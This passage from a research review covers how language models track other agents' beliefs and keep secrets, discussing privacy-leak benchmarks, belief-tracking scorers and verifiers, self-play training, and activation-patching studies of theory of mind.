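| Three agents, secrets removed, no transcript for the writer | 15.0% | 8.5% | 23.0% |

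The paper's headline result for ConfAIde is an 18% reduction in leaks, which matches the fall from 23% to 5%, or 18 percentage points. But the same set-up raised omissions from 12% to 20%, so the share of summaries with at least one fault hardly changed. Labelling the secrets and withholding the transcript worked better overall, though the margins of error are 5 to 6 points.

The single agent that followed all the steps leaked less than any of the teams, but it omitted public facts in a third of its summaries. So GPT-4o could recognise the secret well enough to keep it out, but had difficulty leaving it out without also dropping public facts.

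In the last row of the table, the writer had no transcript and worked only from the supposedly public list, so any secret in its summary must have got past the checker. Li and colleagues found private information in 25.5% of the lists that GPT-4o's checker had supposedly cleaned. The labelled lists contained private information 83% of the time, as intended, yet led to fewer leaks. A writer that sees related items marked as private may realise that the checker missed one, but a cleaned list gives no such warning. The better design depends on the model, however, because when the writer had the transcript, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B leaked in 24% of summaries with labels and only 3% with removal.

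On PrivacyLens, where agents take actions such as sending emails, the three-agent setups improved privacy by 15 to 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Helpfulness fell only from 2.56 to 2.53 on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o3 reached the highest privacy rate, over 92%, but its helpfulness was below 1.6.

The checker makes its own judgements, so none of this needs a trusted record of who saw what. But developers have to write separate privacy rules for fields such as medicine and law. Restricting what each agent sees can also make teamwork harder. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), strict separation of information created a serious coordination problem for teams of language models, although exploration let them match teams whose information was not separated.

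### Records of belief outside the model

Instead of hiding text, a developer can give the model help with tracking. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, did this with a program based on dynamic epistemic logic, which works out what each character believes after every sentence of a story. They used it to train a scorer:

1. The program computes the correct beliefs, step by step, for 20,000 stories in the style of *HI-TOM*.
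2. GPT-4o-mini writes out its own reasoning about the same stories, and each step counts as right or wrong according to the program.
3. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learns from these labels to score reasoning steps.
4. At test time, a small model writes up to 1,024 solutions to a new question, and the scores determine which answer wins.

This raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on *HI-TOM* from 47.4% to 81.0%, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.1% to 84.5%. Taking the most common of the many answers did not help. It would have removed random errors if the models were usually right, so they seem to have made the same mistakes repeatedly.

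Some of the gain comes from the scorer's ability, so it does not establish that the small models could already reason about beliefs and only needed their tracking checked. *HI-TOM* offers at most 15 answers, so the right one will often turn up by luck among 1,024 attempts, and the scorer is larger than Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the same kind of story. Wu and colleagues also write that they selected the best of four ways to combine the scores for each question. If they knew the right answers when they did so, the results are too high. On Kosinski's handwritten stories, which the scorer had not trained on, Qwen3-4B improved by only 5 points, from 84.4% to 89.4%.

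The logic program needs a complete record of who was present at each event. After training, the scorer needs only the story, but the *HI-TOM* stories mention every entrance and exit. The main drawback is the number of solutions the model has to write.

The verifier that He and colleagues built keeps a record of who has publicly committed to each claim in a conversation, which other claims it rests on, and whether it still stands. A language model translates each message into updates to the record, and an ordinary program applies them. In one test, new facts replaced 35% to 40% of the earlier ones. On questions that required combining several facts, five models scored 4% to 13% when they searched the original text and 64% to 74% with the record. In long open-ended conversations, the record raised the average score from 0.202 to 0.249 where someone had revised a relevant premise, but made no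 real difference where every premise still stood (0.347 with the record and 0.353 without). This pattern is good evidence that out-of-date information caused part of the trouble.

These tests cover facts that changed, not facts that some agents never received. The same kind of record could also list who received each message, but its value for private knowledge is still untested. The language model used 96,600 tokens to create the record for a 6,000-token text, and shorter prompts saved that many tokens after about 16 questions.

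Some beliefs leave no trace in a message log, and an observer has to infer them from behaviour. Suppose a player is equally likely to expect a key in box 1 or box 2. She would walk to box 1 with probability 0.9 if she expected the key there, and with probability 0.2 if she expected it in box 2. Once she walks to box 1, the probability that she expects the key there is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes LaBToM, a system that uses a player's moves in maze puzzles to judge claims about what the player believes. A language model translates sentences like "the player thinks box 3 is empty" into formulas, and a separate program calculates how well they fit the player's moves. LaBToM's ratings of these sentences had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with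 0.52 for the best GPT-4o set-up. When Ying and colleagues made the program assume that the player already knew where every key was, the correlation fell to 0.10. That assumption is a form of the curse of knowledge, and LaBToM's agreement with people depended on avoiding it.

The comparison with GPT-4o favours LaBToM somewhat, because its creators tuned it on the same human ratings. LaBToM also needs a full description of the maze, the possible goals and what the player can see, and a negotiation doesn't come with such a description. LaBToM only judges sentences about beliefs, so its success doesn't show whether GPT-4o would act well if someone gave it the right belief.

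### Training, and what happens when the belief is right

*EpiAgent* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, plays against itself in a bargaining game and a version of Kuhn poker, which uses very few cards. Each player has a secret persona that encourages a particular style of bargaining or betting. Before every move, the model guesses its opponent's persona, then uses that guess to choose an action. Training alternates between the guessing step and the action step. A guess earns a higher reward the better it predicts what the model observes next, so training doesn't need a record of the true personas.

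A version that trained only the choice of action earned 0.204 on average in bargaining, compared with 0.321 for the full version. In poker, the figures were 0.031 and 0.091. The experimenters then took the fully trained model and replaced its guesses during play. These are its average rewards against an untrained opponent:

| Game and role | Random persona | Model's own guess | True persona |
|---|---|---|---|
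| Bargaining, agent 0 | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| Bargaining, agent 1 | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Poker, agent 0 | 0.049 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| Poker, agent 1 | 0.091 | 0.172 | 0.195 |

The belief affects how well the model plays. In three of the four rows, its own guess achieves 72% to 80% of the improvement that the true persona brings over a random one. For agent 1 in bargaining, the share is only 23%, so better guesses would help most there. The random personas are wrong most of the time and may mislead the model, so the table probably overstates the benefit of the guesses over having no belief. The guesses also cover only first-order facts about the opponent's style. A similar test of guesses about price limits, or about what the opponent thinks the model knows, would be more relevant to the van sale.

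A correct belief about what another agent knows is often not enough for a model to predict or act correctly. In *SimpleToM*, Llama-3.1-8B still made many wrong predictions after being reminded what the character knew, and most models lost most of their EAST games even when prompted to consider what the other player knew.

Training directly on questions about beliefs has a poorer record. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that simple shortcuts could reach up to 99% accuracy on such training tasks. Belief questions were especially prone to this because a model can often answer them by tracking objects, without considering anyone's mind. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) compares a small model's results on familiar and unfamiliar question types after reinforcement learning, and concludes that what the model learned does not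 generalize. Improvement on questions similar to those used in training is therefore weak evidence of better belief tracking, as with Flan-T5 XL's high scores on *FANToM*.

Privacy training has shown more promise. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a model that learned from about 700 invented examples, with rewards based on contextual integrity. Afterwards it made far fewer improper disclosures on PrivacyLens and remained about as useful. With so few examples, the training probably changed what the model did with facts it could already recognise as private, rather than giving it a new ability to work out who knows what. But the training also encouraged explicit reasoning, so it is unclear whether the model learned the norms better or just began to think about them before acting.

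### Changing a belief inside the model

Researchers can also alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Zhu and others (2024), who could read the beliefs of different agents from these activations with simple classifiers. When they altered the activations, the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions changed substantially.

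Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Another sentence states whether Bob can see what Carla does. If he can't, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe is in the cup?" is "unknown". The researchers ran the model on a second version in which he could see her, and copied the activations for that sentence into the run where he couldn't. The model then named the drink, even though Bob still couldn't see Carla in the story it was given.

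In Llama-3-70B, this worked when they copied activations at the sentence about who can see whom, from roughly layers 10 to 23. From layer 31 on, they had to change the activations at the question and answer instead. Between those ranges, they had to change both. They propose that the model leaves a marker at the sentence and looks back to it when it reaches the question, which they call a lookback.

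A further experiment shows what the model stores before it answers. The correct answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, in the original story and tea, the first drink mentioned, in the twin. Copying the twin's activations at the final word from layers 34 to 52 into the original changed the answer to beer, which was the first drink in the original story and did not appear in the twin. At those layers, the model had evidently stored the position "the first drink" but had not yet retrieved the drink itself. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer to tea.

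Prakash and colleagues found corresponding results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. These models therefore have an internal representation of who can see whom, and it affects the beliefs they report. But each experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly, so the results explain success better than failure. Other models may work differently, since Gemma-3-27B answered only 39% of the questions correctly when the story specified who could see whom. The researchers also confirmed the mechanism on BigToM, which also uses short stories. The model had no secret to keep or action to choose in any of these experiments, so it remains unknown whether a model uses the same representation when it writes a message for the seller, which is where the role-play models went wrong.

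Intervening on such a mechanism could also affect more than beliefs about people. Sahin and colleagues found components in Qwen2.5-14B that detect when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and these components also take part in tasks that involve no natural language. Strengthening them to make a negotiating agent more careful about what the other side knows might change its behaviour on those tasks too.
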